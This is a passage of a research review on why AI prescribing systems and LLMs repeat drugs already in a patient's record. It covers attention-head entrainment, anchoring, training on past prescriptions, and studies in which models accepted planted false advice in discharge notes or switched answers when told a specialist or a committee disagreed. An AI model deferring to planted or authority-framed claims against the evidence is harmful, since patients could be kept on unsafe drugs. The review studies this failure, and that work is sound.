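Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact and concluded that the heads were specific to the task. If so, heads found using prompts about capital cities would reveal little about how a model handles drug names. Two later studies found more overlap between the sets.

Liu and Chu ran separate searches for 16 kinds of fact and kept the heads found in at least half of the searches. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's total. Switching them off reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Switching off the heads chosen for each kind of fact reduced it further, to 0.05, but also lowered accuracy more. Without any distracting context, accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for the shared heads.

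*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) tested the overlap more directly in Llama-3.1-8B. Its prompts put a true fact before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They covered 19 kinds of relation, from capitals to materials and body parts. Removing 80 heads chosen across all 19 relations restored, on average, 146% of the lead that the correct answer had lost when the first fact was added. Removing 80 heads chosen for the particular relation restored 140%. A figure above 100% means the correct answer ended up further ahead than it had been without the first fact.

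Of the 80 heads from the combined search, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation search. Heads that those searches rarely selected restored only 8%. Heads chosen for one relation still worked best on that relation, and slightly better on similar relations than on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi repeated the main experiments on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Some of the heads that copy city names may therefore also copy drug names. But neither study tested drug names, which often have several tokens, and Zheng and Shi used only single-token answers. They also measured recovery only in cases where the distraction had clearly weakened the correct answer, about three-quarters of their test set.

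### How the right answer loses support

A distracting word can become more likely in the answer when its own score rises or when the correct answer's score falls. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the second effect in five open models. In its running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered Berlin's logit by 1.1, even though the added sentence mentions no other capital.

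The researchers traced part of this loss to what they call intrusion heads. Without the extra sentence, these heads put most of their weight on the question and the marker that opens the text. Adding the sentence shifts some of that weight to the irrelevant words, and information from the question contributes less to the correct answer. The heads also raise the scores of the irrelevant words and of words associated with them. None of the 20 strongest intrusion heads was among those the researchers identified as causing entrainment, so blocking entrainment alone might not fix this problem.

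A long list of old drugs in a medical record might similarly make a model less likely to recommend a drug that isn't on the list. That could contribute to omissions such as the missing SGLT2 inhibitor in the first section's example. The boost to associated words might also help explain why a model would replace ibuprofen with diclofenac, a closely related drug. No one has tested either idea on prescriptions.

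The study includes one biomedical test, PubMedQA, in which a model answers research questions from the abstract of a paper. Kukreja and colleagues added irrelevant abstracts to the prompt, then stopped about ten intrusion heads from drawing on the context. This recovered 63% of the accuracy lost to the extra abstracts, averaged over four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The mean across this and three non-medical tests was 57%. The researchers had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, so heads found in general text can also affect answers about biomedical text.

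Entrainment and induction are different ways of copying, but the results also show that a single head can do both. Removing the repeated cue that an induction head relies on weakened copying but did not stop it, and some of the same heads contributed with and without the cue.

### When a number pulls the answer

Numbers in the prompt can shift an answer even if the model never repeats them. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 100 questions that an LLM drafted and people checked and revised. In 60 of them, the model first had to say whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimate it. In the other 40, an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result, came before a question such as how much a pelican weighs.

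A question counted as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and large enough. For the first type, the median answers after a high and a low figure had to differ by more than 40% of the gap between the figures. Among 11 models, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, which reasoned before answering, to 60.5% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. GPT-4o was anchored on 27.3%.

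To find where the effect arises, Huang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten anchored questions, disrupting the model's internal state and then restoring it one layer and one token at a time. Restoring the anchor-related tokens made a difference only before the middle layers, so the researchers describe anchoring as a shallow effect.

The bias could still be present in later layers, because by then the information may have moved from the number's position to the end of the prompt. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a move for drug names. In two open models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ending of a drug's name (such as "-cillin") affected the answer mainly through the name's own position in roughly layers 2 to 10, and mainly through the final position of the prompt in later layers.

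Reasoning before answering reduced anchoring somewhat. The two models that did this had the lowest shares of anchored questions, although they differed from the others in many other ways. A prompt that asked the model to set a standard for its judgment before answering reduced the share from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The share stayed about the same in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 40.0% without the prompt and 40.8% with it.

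In prescribing, the most obvious parallel is the dose. If the record says that a patient takes 2 g of metformin a day, the model might recommend a higher dose than it otherwise would, even after the patient's kidney function has declined. Huang and colleagues did not test doses. A previous dose is also useful evidence about what the patient can tolerate, unlike the slot machine's number.

### From capital cities to drugs

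Entrainment could plausibly cause models to copy drugs from a patient's record when prescribing, but these experiments do not show that it does. Their prompts usually contain one distracting fact and one short question. A patient's record may contain thousands of words and a dozen drugs, which compete with one another as well as with unlisted drugs. Each attention head divides a fixed total weight among all the text, so a single entry in a record might have less influence than a single sentence in these tests. But a drug that appears in the medication list, the nurses' notes and the discharge summary has several chances to influence the answer.

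Another limitation is that the head experiments used open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internal workings to switch off its heads. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may bring in facts that count against a listed drug, but it may also repeat the drug's name several times.

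The biggest difference is that a medication list is relevant to the question, unlike a sentence about Ottawa before a question about mangoes. A higher score for metformin would help the model reach the right answer. But entrainment alone would raise the scores for both metformin and pioglitazone, so to get both right, the rest of the network has to use the heart failure diagnosis to lower the score for pioglitazone.

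A higher probability for a drug's name doesn't always make a recommendation for that drug more likely, since the word "pioglitazone" appears in both "stop pioglitazone" and "continue pioglitazone". Entrainment can directly affect the choice only when naming a drug amounts to recommending it, as in a list of drugs to prescribe. LAMO, the system from the previous section, instead answered yes or no about one named drug at a time. Having that drug on the patient's list might still have influenced the answer, but not by making the drug's name more likely.

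### An experiment on drug names

Other research suggests that entrainment could be tested in prescribing, though none of it appears to have done so. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV to locate the internal representations of clinical concepts in open models. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent groups of drugs, but did not examine individual drugs or identify the attention heads involved.

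A direct test would separate a drug's name from the fact that the patient takes it. For the man with heart failure, that would require four versions of the same record:

| | Name appears | Name does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Record shows he takes the drug | "Takes pioglitazone 30 mg daily" | "Takes a thiazolidinedione daily" |
| Record does not show he takes it | "The clinic's pioglitazone leaflet is out of print" | No mention |

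Pioglitazone is a thiazolidinedione. The researchers would prompt the model for a plain list of drugs to prescribe and record the probability of the full name "pioglitazone" and of a better alternative. If the sentence about the leaflet made pioglitazone more likely, the name alone would have had an effect, because the sentence contains no information about the patient. The top row would show whether the name adds anything when the prompt already includes information about what he takes. That comparison would isolate the name's effect less well, because concept heads might connect the class with the drug.

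Using similar logic, Mo and colleagues replaced the beginning, the ending or both parts of 653 real drug names with invented syllables and measured how much each part contributed to a model's answers. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the ending for 206 of the drugs.

The second stage would test whether entrainment heads cause the effect. Researchers could switch off the shared heads that Liu and Chu or Zheng and Shi found using ordinary facts, then compare the result with that of switching off an equal number of random heads in the same model. They would need many cases, including some in which the listed drug is harmful and some in which it is still the best choice. They would also need to run each case without the list, to rule out gaps in the model's medical knowledge as the cause.

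If entrainment causes copying, switching off these heads should reduce recommendations of harmful listed drugs much more than recommendations of listed drugs that are still appropriate. If both fell equally, the model would probably be using the heads for ordinary reading of the record, and switching them off could make it omit drugs that patients still need.

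## Does training on past prescriptions teach models to repeat them?

Training a model to predict what doctors prescribed rewards it for repeating old prescriptions, because doctors renew most drugs from one visit to the next. The evidence comes mainly from small neural networks built for medication recommendation. These networks predict drugs already in the record far better than new ones, and one of them has a component that copies drugs from earlier visits. The studies report accuracy scores and ablations, but none ran a counterfactual test, such as removing a listed drug from the record to see whether the model still recommends it. General chatbots may acquire the same tendency from their training text, but this is only conjecture.

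### What repetition earns

Researchers train such a network on the records of patients with several hospital visits. The network receives the diagnoses and procedures from the latest visit, usually with the prescriptions from earlier visits, and outputs a probability *p* for every drug. The usual training penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −log *p* for each drug the doctor prescribed and −log(1 − *p*) for every other drug. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. In testing, the network recommends every drug whose probability passes a threshold, and the researchers compare that list with what the doctor prescribed.

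Suppose a patient's last prescription was A, B, C, D and E, and the new one is A, B, C, D and F.

| Recommendation | What the model did | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Repeated the old list | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A, B, F | Made the switch, but left out C and D | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C, D | Stopped E, but missed F | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | Started F, but kept E | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.91 |
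| A, B, C, D, F | Matched the doctor | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeating the old list scores 0.67 even though it misses the doctor's only change, replacing E with F. A model that makes the switch but omits two routine drugs scores lower. Correct changes raise the score, so copying is never the best possible answer, but it earns most of the available score without any clinical judgment.

The training penalty also favors repeating past prescriptions. Suppose a patient's record lists five drugs, and doctors will renew four and stop one, but the network cannot predict which. If it gives each listed drug a probability *p* of being prescribed again, its average penalty for a listed drug is −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.8. With 131 drug classes, as in two of the systems below, 126 are not on the list. If doctors start one of these, the best estimate for each is 1/126,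 or about 0.8%. A network that recommends every drug with a probability above 0.5 will then recommend all five listed drugs and no new ones.

A network can lower its penalty further by learning why doctors change prescriptions, but only if the data include the reasons. Most of these systems receive only codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. If a patient's eGFR fell to 25 and nobody coded the kidney disease, the network could not learn that the low eGFR was why the doctor stopped metformin.

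### Predicting only the changes

*Change Matters* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) measured how much prescriptions and diagnoses overlap between consecutive visits in MIMIC-III. The average Jaccard score was around 0.5 for prescriptions and below 0.2 for diagnoses. For two prescription lists of equal length, a score of 0.5 means they share two-thirds of their drugs.

That overlap of 0.5 is, by definition, the Jaccard score of a model that repeats the last prescription. GAMENet, the strongest of the earlier systems in the comparison, scored 0.498. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Yang and colleagues did not include copying as a baseline and their 0.5 is a rounded average for the whole dataset. Still, years of work on full-list prediction had apparently produced little improvement over repetition.

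Yang and colleagues argued that predicting the changes was more useful, and built a system called MICRON to do it. MICRON turns the diagnoses and procedures from each visit into a vector, then subtracts the previous visit's vector from the current one. A second network uses the difference to raise or lower a running score for each drug. A drug joins the list if its score rises above an upper threshold, leaves if its score falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps its current status.

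MICRON therefore still repeats by default, and one of the ablations shows what this default does. Yang and colleagues replaced the two thresholds with a single cut-off of 0.5, so that no drug could stay on the list merely because it was already there:

| Version of MICRON | Jaccard | Errors in additions, per visit | Errors in removals, per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | 0.523 | 6.09 | 5.85 |
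| One threshold | 0.507 | 7.22 | 5.08 |

The errors include both missed changes and wrong ones. Keeping drugs by default improved the overall Jaccard score and the additions but made the removals less accurate, so someone who looked only at the Jaccard score would have chosen the version that was worse at stopping drugs. Neither version predicted changes well. Each made about six errors in additions and six in removals per visit, which is a lot given that patients in LAMO's sample from the same database received about 23 drugs per stay.

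### A network with a copy module

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation*, took the opposite approach to the same overlap and built a network, COGNet, that can copy drugs from a patient's earlier prescriptions. They found that at most visits in MIMIC-III, a large portion of the prescribed drugs had been prescribed to the patient before. In their example, a patient came to hospital twice with pneumonia and sepsis, the second time with a stomach ulcer as well. Each prescription contained 14 drug classes, nine of which were in both. Repeating the first list at the second visit would have given a Jaccard score of 0.47 (nine shared classes out of 19 distinct ones).

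COGNet builds a prescription one drug class at a time. At each step it calculates two sets of probabilities. One comes from the current diagnoses, the current procedures and the classes it has already chosen. The other covers only classes from the patient's earlier visits. To calculate a copy probability, COGNet multiplies two numbers: how closely the earlier visit resembles the current one, and how well the drug class fits at this step. If the class appeared at several visits, it adds up the products, so drugs that doctors have prescribed often get an advantage. It then mixes the two sets:

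P(class) = *w* × P_generate(class) + (1 − *w*) × P_copy(class)

The network recalculates the weight *w*, which lies between 0 and 1, at every step. An example with invented numbers shows how a copy module with only a fifth of the weight can put an old, harmful drug ahead of a new, useful one. Suppose *w* is 0.8 for the 68-year-old man with heart failure whose list includes ibuprofen. COGNet gives beta-blockers a probability of 0.30 and NSAIDs 0.10 based on his diagnoses. The copy probability is 0.90 for NSAIDs and zero for beta-blockers, which he has never taken. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26 for NSAIDs and 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 for beta-blockers.

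The ablations on MIMIC-III give a more favourable picture of copying:

| Version of COGNet | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.534 | 0.687 |
| No copy module | 0.516 | 0.671 |
| Copying without comparing visits | 0.512 | 0.663 |
| No diagnoses | 0.494 | 0.650 |

Copying slightly improved COGNet's score, but only when the model compared how similar the visits were. Without that comparison, copying was slightly worse than no copying. Diagnoses mattered more than copying or the comparison. At its best, the copying module works more like continuing a treatment because the patient's condition is much the same.

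But the similarity scores for a patient's past visits always add up to 1, so if there is only one past visit, it gets the full weight, no matter how different the patient's condition was at the time. Patients in this dataset had 2.37 visits on average, so this must have happened often. In those cases, COGNet could avoid an outdated drug only by scoring it as a poor fit at that step or by putting less weight on copying.

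### Scoring new drugs separately

Removing repeated drugs from the data is one way to stop repetition from inflating the score. In *Contrastive Learning on Medical Intents for Sequential Prescription Recommendation*, Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2024) did this for ARCI, a system that reads a patient's past prescriptions and predicts only drugs the patient has never had. They argued that continuing a long-term treatment is not very difficult, and that training on repeats could favour everyday drugs such as painkillers and vitamins over rarer but equally important ones.

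They also ran the test with repeats included. These are the F1 scores on MIMIC-III for ARCI and four older systems:

| System | With repeated drugs | Without repeated drugs |
|---|---|---|
| ARCI | 0.606 | 0.299 |
| MoleRec | 0.595 | 0.228 |
| SafeDrug | 0.590 | 0.190 |
| MICRON | 0.566 | 0.228 |
| RETAIN | 0.565 | 0.263 |

Without repeats, every score fell by more than half. Part of that drop would occur even in a system that never copied, because new drugs are rarer and harder to predict. The ranking also changed. RETAIN, a network from 2016, has the lowest score in the table with repeats and the second-highest without them, so a ranking that includes repeats can hide which system is better at choosing new treatments. In a second dataset, from a hospital in Kansas, ARCI's score fell much less, from 0.341 to 0.283.

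A system trained without repeated drugs isn't trained to decide when to stop a drug, such as whether the man with heart failure should stay on pioglitazone. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues describe repeated drugs as "proven to be effective and safe", but they offer no data for this, and a drug that was safe last year may not be safe after a new diagnosis.

*Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* tested EviDrug in November 2026. The test kept all the drugs but scored "continued" classes, which appear somewhere in the patient's earlier record, separately from "new" ones. It covered MIMIC-IV and two other intensive-care databases, NWICU from Northwestern in Chicago and SICdb from Salzburg in Austria. The table gives F1 scores for continued classes first and new classes second.

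| System | MIMIC-IV | NWICU | SICdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviDrug | 0.743 / 0.463 | 0.720 / 0.403 | 0.752 / 0.448 |
| MICRON | 0.695 / 0.428 | 0.620 / 0.347 | 0.731 / 0.434 |
| ARCI | 0.658 / 0.306 | 0.682 / 0.320 | 0.741 / 0.391 |
| COGNet | 0.611 / 0.367 | 0.666 / 0.278 | 0.740 / 0.365 |

All 13 systems in the full comparison did better on continued classes than on new ones in all three databases. EviDrug had the best scores for both groups in every database. COGNet, which has a copy module, had the lowest score for new classes in NWICU and SICdb. ARCI had the lowest in MIMIC-IV, perhaps because it reads past prescriptions but not diagnoses.

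A high score for continued drugs is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors renewed earlier prescriptions. If 59% of the old classes recurred, a rule that recommended every one of them would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74, the same as EviDrug's score on MIMIC-IV. The comparison includes no such rule. EviDrug also recommends any class with a predicted probability of at least 0.3, so it would keep a listed drug even with a 65% predicted chance that the doctor would stop it.

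These tests can also miss the change that matters most to a patient, because EviDrug, ARCI and COGNet predict broad drug classes. The classification they use puts metformin, pioglitazone and the SGLT2 inhibitors in one class, glucose-lowering drugs other than insulin. If the man's doctor replaced pioglitazone with dapagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, his list of classes would stay the same. A perfect score would therefore not show whether the system had kept pioglitazone, which can worsen his heart failure.

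### An instruction to keep every drug

Some systems that use LLMs explicitly instruct them to repeat current drugs, and PACE-RAG is the clearest case. Huh and colleagues describe it as keeping current drugs unless the record documents a reason to stop, but the prompt for the final step tells the model to put every active drug into the new prescription. It includes the line "NEVER miss or drop a drug from the Active History". If the model followed this prompt exactly, the man with heart failure would stay on pioglitazone whatever his scan showed.

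Huh and colleagues designed PACE-RAG to solve a different problem. Systems that look up similar patients tend to recommend drugs that are common among those patients, whether or not the current patient needs them. TreatRAG, the rival system of this kind, also drops drugs without good reason. Huh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the changes on each system's lists, and it classed 4,821 of TreatRAG's removals as unsupported, compared with 724 of PACE-RAG's. But a system that rarely removes drugs will make few unsupported removals, and this count leaves out the drugs it should have removed.

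A separate breakdown shows how often each system made the same decision as the doctors. The systems ran on small open models, Llama-3.1-8B from 2024 and Qwen3-8B from 2025.

| Records | System | Kept, of drugs doctors kept | Stopped, of drugs doctors stopped | Started, of drugs doctors started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | Plain model | 85.16% | 18.75% | 5.43% |
| Parkinson's | TreatRAG | 98.61% | 3.47% | 15.84% |
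| Parkinson's | PACE-RAG | 99.85% | 1.39% | 0.90% |
| MIMIC-IV | Plain model | 49.45% | 59.92% | 0.43% |
| MIMIC-IV | TreatRAG | 43.08% | 61.38% | 1.04% |
| MIMIC-IV | PACE-RAG | 93.40% | 7.78% | 1.54% |

On the Parkinson's records, PACE-RAG missed about 99% of the drugs that doctors stopped and 99% of those they started. It still had the highest F1 score of the three systems and the highest accuracy on keep-or-stop decisions, at 89.99%. Judging from these figures, doctors kept about 90% of the active drugs, so a rule of never stopping any drug would have been just as accurate. (The 83% carry-over in the earlier comparison is an average over visits, while this figure pools all the drugs.) On MIMIC-IV, doctors kept about 65%, so the same rule would have been slightly more accurate than PACE-RAG, which scored 63.67%.

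Huh and colleagues argue that the instruction to keep every drug does not explain PACE-RAG's results. When they removed it, F1 went from 80.84% to 80.73% on the Parkinson's records and from 47.22% to 47.46% on MIMIC-IV. This is good evidence that the score doesn't depend on the instruction. It doesn't show that the system stopped relying on old drugs, because the prompt for the first draft also instructs the model to start from the active history. The paper does not report how many drugs the system discontinued without the instruction.

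The plain models also received that first-draft prompt, which told them to begin with the old drugs. Their results, here and in the earlier comparison with the copied list, therefore do not show how much an LLM repeats past prescriptions without that instruction.

In another ablation, Huh and colleagues copied the previous list and asked an LLM to revise it using the current record. The revisions lowered F1 from 80.06% to 78.00% on the Parkinson's records and from 40.57% to 34.62% on MIMIC-IV, so the scoring favored leaving the list unchanged.

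### The doctor's prescription as the correct answer

All these scores treat the doctor's prescription as correct. If the man's doctor overlooked pioglitazone and renewed it, a model would get credit for keeping it and lose points for stopping it. It would also lose points for choosing paracetamol for his knee if the doctor had chosen an anti-inflammatory gel, although both are reasonable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using existing prescriptions as the gold standard "might be a limitation".

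A model that learns to imitate doctors will learn their mistakes along with their good decisions, so imitating them well does not make it safe. In MIMIC-III, about 8.4% of the drug pairs that doctors prescribed together have a known interaction. The figure for COGNet's recommendations was 8.5%, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign that the model mimics doctors well. Many of these combinations are acceptable if someone monitors the patient, so these figures do not mean that 8% of pairs were mistakes.

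Renewals are also hard to interpret, because the record looks the same whether a doctor renewed a drug after careful thought or because it was already on the screen. When a model and a doctor both keep a drug, they may have reached the same sound decision, or both may have copied the list. RxEval, the test of single prescribing decisions, avoids part of this problem by leaving out continued orders.

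### Is repetition a sensible default?

One can reasonably argue for building systems that keep drugs unless there is a reason to stop. Doctors kept nine out of ten drugs in the Parkinson's records, and most of those decisions were presumably right. Stopping some drugs suddenly can also be dangerous. A patient who abruptly stops levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, can develop severe stiffness and a high fever, and one who abruptly stops a beta-blocker can develop angina. The plain model is alarming by this standard because it dropped about 15% of the Parkinson's drugs that doctors kept.

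Specialists seem comfortable with the cautious approach. Three Parkinson's specialists compared answers from PACE-RAG and TreatRAG without knowing which was which, and preferred PACE-RAG in 43% of comparisons and TreatRAG in 31%, with the rest tied. But the comparison used only 30 cases, and Huh and colleagues do not say how many of them contained a drug that should have been stopped. None of the studies in this section measured harm to patients, either from abrupt changes or from drugs continued too long.

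The danger of sudden changes is a reason to review a drug before stopping it, and often to reduce the dose gradually, but it does not justify never removing one. The right default also depends on the drug. Keeping levodopa for another month while a doctor investigates is usually safe, but keeping pioglitazone after a diagnosis of heart failure may not be. Under Jaccard and F1, either drug counts as one error if it is wrongly kept.

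One case the specialists reviewed shows how easy it is to justify keeping a drug. The patient had taken amantadine for parkinsonism through three visits, with worsening tremor at the first, poor balance at the second and shaking hands at the third. At the current visit he complained of a numb leg. PACE-RAG recommended continuing amantadine, on the grounds that it was "effective for managing symptoms" and the patient was stable. Continuing may well have been right, but the notes contain no evidence that the drug had helped, and the same explanation would fit almost anyone taking it.

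### General chatbots

These studies' findings about networks trained on prescriptions may not apply to general chatbots. COGNet and EviDrug learned from hospital records and data on known drug interactions, and EviDrug has fewer than 8 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small LLM. A general LLM first learns from an enormous range of text, and prescriptions are at most a tiny part of it.

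Some of that text could still train a model to repeat drug names. A hospital discharge summary often lists the drugs a patient took before admission, then the drugs to take at home. Many names appear in both lists, so a model that learned to repeat the first list would predict much of the second. If the training text contains many such notes, the arithmetic at the start of this section also applies to them.

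Other medical text could have the opposite effect, because case reports often describe a drug that harmed a patient and had to be stopped, and guidelines and textbooks explain when not to prescribe a drug. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each kind it contains. Later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and give correct answers, could strengthen or weaken any tendency the text created.

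The plain models in Huh and colleagues' breakdown are the closest test here of general LLMs, because they were not trained on these prescriptions. On MIMIC-IV, the plain model did not consistently repeat earlier prescriptions. It dropped about 51% of the drugs that doctors kept, even though it was instructed to start from the old list. This may be partly because Huh and colleagues limited answers to a few hundred tokens, which could have cut long hospital lists short.

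More worryingly, the model's choices depended little on whether a drug should stay. It dropped 60% of the MIMIC-IV drugs that doctors stopped and about 51% of those they kept. On the Parkinson's records, it dropped 19% and 15%, respectively. Telling such a model to change more or less of the list would mostly trade drugs wrongly kept for drugs wrongly dropped, or vice versa.

LLMs fine-tuned on prescriptions, such as LAMO, start with general medical knowledge, then learn from the same records and answer key as the specialised networks. Fine-tuning could therefore teach them to repeat old drugs, but none of these studies compared how many drugs an LLM wrongly kept before and after fine-tuning.

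## Do models take what the record says on trust?

Models sometimes take what the record says on trust. In tests published in 2026, they accepted almost half of the false recommendations that researchers had planted in hospital discharge notes, and they followed a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a senior doctor. These results suggest a third possible cause of copying, besides repeated words and training on past prescriptions. A listed drug implies that a clinician once judged it right for the patient, and a model may defer to that judgement. Most of the evidence comes from tests that kept a case the same and changed the opinion attached to it. None of them varied a medication list, so applying the results to listed drugs is an inference.

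### When deference is reasonable

Doctors also defer to one another's prescriptions. *Barriers and facilitators to deprescribing in primary care*, a systematic review, found that GPs were reluctant to deprescribe (stop or reduce a drug whose harm now outweighs its benefit) when specialists elsewhere had started the drug. In a qualitative study, *Weighing the necessities and concerns of deprescribing among older ambulatory patients*, some doctors were unsure what the original prescriber had intended. Others found it easier to continue a drug than to review the whole list, a reason that, unlike the first, has no bearing on whether the drug is right.

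The prescriber may have had good reasons that were never recorded. The patient may have reacted badly to the usual alternative, tried another drug without success, or refused injections. A model given only the record should allow for this. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much.

Suppose the other facts in a record give a drug a 40% chance of being the right choice, or odds of 2 to 3. Suppose also that the drug is listed for 60% of the patients for whom it is right and 20% of those for whom it is wrong. Finding it on the list then triples the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. These numbers are made up, but in general a listing supports a drug only if the drug is more likely to be listed when it is the right choice than when it is the wrong one.

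The pioglitazone on the 68-year-old man's list does not meet this condition. It is wrong for him because he has heart failure, but his doctor prescribed it before anyone knew that. It would be on his list whether or not his heart had since weakened, so its presence is no evidence that it is safe for him now.

An entry may also not reflect anyone's current judgement. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) points out that clinic notes often record stops, pauses and changes that may be missing from the structured medication history. If staff copied a drug from one note into the next two, the three mentions represent one decision. When the record contains the prescriber's reason, such as the man's diabetes, a model that gives full weight to both the reason and the prescription counts some of the evidence twice.

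### A cough that began before the drug

To judge how much weight to give a listing, a model has to work out what happened first. One very small test suggests that many models from 2025 and early 2026 could get this wrong even in a case a few sentences long. Peter Farag, a specialist in internal medicine, devised the test, and Polevikov (2026) published the results in *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs*.

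In September 2025 Farag gave eight models a case and asked what had triggered the patient's cough. In the case, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain starts coughing. She then goes for a check-up, where she forgets to mention the cough, learns that she has high blood pressure and is prescribed enalapril. All eight models answered that enalapril had triggered the cough. Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, and a dry cough is a well-known side effect of these drugs, but enalapril cannot have caused a cough that began before she took it.

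Farag repeated the test with 13 models in March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time. Grok 4.20 was right in some of its 40 runs, mainly the longer ones. The other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed every time, though Polevikov gives the number of runs only for Grok. Farag's preferred answer, acid reflux without heartburn, is debatable because asthma can also cause a cough, but blaming enalapril is wrong whichever diagnosis is right.

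Some models advised stopping the drug that the doctor had just started, so this mistake was not deference to the prescriber. Farag attributes it to training text, which links ACE inhibitors with dry coughs so often that the association overrode the order of events. This is indirectly relevant to copying, because a model that loses track of whether a drug or a symptom came first might also fail to notice that a prescription predates a diagnosis.

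### False advice in discharge notes

The largest test of whether models accept what a record contains appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Its first author, Mahmud Omar, also led the drug advertisement experiment. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers used three kinds of text: real discharge summaries from MIMIC with one false recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors wrote and checked. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and the University of Nebraska Medical Center both report 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's announcement reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

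The basic prompt asked a model to review the text and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect. On average, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases when it was in a discharge note and 8.9% when it came from Reddit. Acceptance was also low in the simulated scenarios. Across all three sources, the rate was about 32%, according to Science-Based Medicine.

The models varied in how often they accepted the false claims. GPT-4o, from 2024, accepted 10.6% of them, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from 2025, accepted up to 64%. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every question. Some other models with medical training did worse than general-purpose models.

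Omar's team takes the gap between discharge notes and Reddit as a sign that models trust confident clinical language. That may be right, but the false claims also differed. One discharge note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which is easier to believe from any source than the Reddit myth about rectal garlic. Doctors also wrote the simulated scenarios, yet models accepted few of the false claims in them, which counts against a simple preference for clinical writing. A cleaner test would put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

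The researchers tested the same claim with different endorsements. Acceptance rose slightly, from 32% to 35%, when the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, but fell by almost 20 percentage points when it added that many people supported it. The question also changed from the basic prompt, which asked the model to find errors, to an example of the senior-clinician prompt, which asked whether the statement was correct and so may invite a yes.

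Failing to flag bad advice is also different from acting on it. A model could overlook one false sentence among several sound recommendations without trusting its author, and the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that overlooked the sentence from one that trusted it.

### The same answer from a student and a specialist

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 exam-style questions about patients, each with an answer attributed to a clinician. They varied only the clinician's rank, to isolate its effect. The table shows how often each model switched to the clinician's answer when its own had been different.

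| Model | Answer from a medical student | From a resident | From an attending physician | From a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

Simple token repetition, including contextual entrainment, would not produce this gradient, because the prompt contains the same answer whatever the clinician's rank. It would also make an answer more likely whenever the prompt mentions it. Yet when the medical student gave the correct answer, GPT-4o's accuracy was 3.2 points lower than with no opinion, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 4.2 points lower. When a specialist gave the same answer, the models' accuracy rose by 10.1 and 8.8 points, respectively.

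Another experiment took cases that GPT-4o had answered correctly and added that a hospital review committee disagreed. GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer in 24.1% of cases when the committee named one, and in 29.6% when it named none and so gave GPT-4o no answer to repeat. Adding that the current guideline supported GPT-4o's original answer cut these figures to 1.3% and 0%. GPT-4o was not shown the guideline, so it took this claim on trust too.

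Giving a reason changed GPT-4o's answers more often than citing a doctor's rank. A doctor's assertion of a wrong answer, without a reason, changed 3.8% of the model's correct answers. A plausible but fabricated argument that didn't mention rank changed 31.2%, and the two combined changed 38.7%. A medication list rarely gives a reason or the prescriber's rank, so it might influence the model only weakly in this way. A specialist's letter explaining why the patient needs the drug could have a much stronger influence.

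Following a specialist more readily than a student is partly sensible, since specialists are more often right. The danger is that the model will follow the specialist even when the case contains enough information to show the specialist is wrong.

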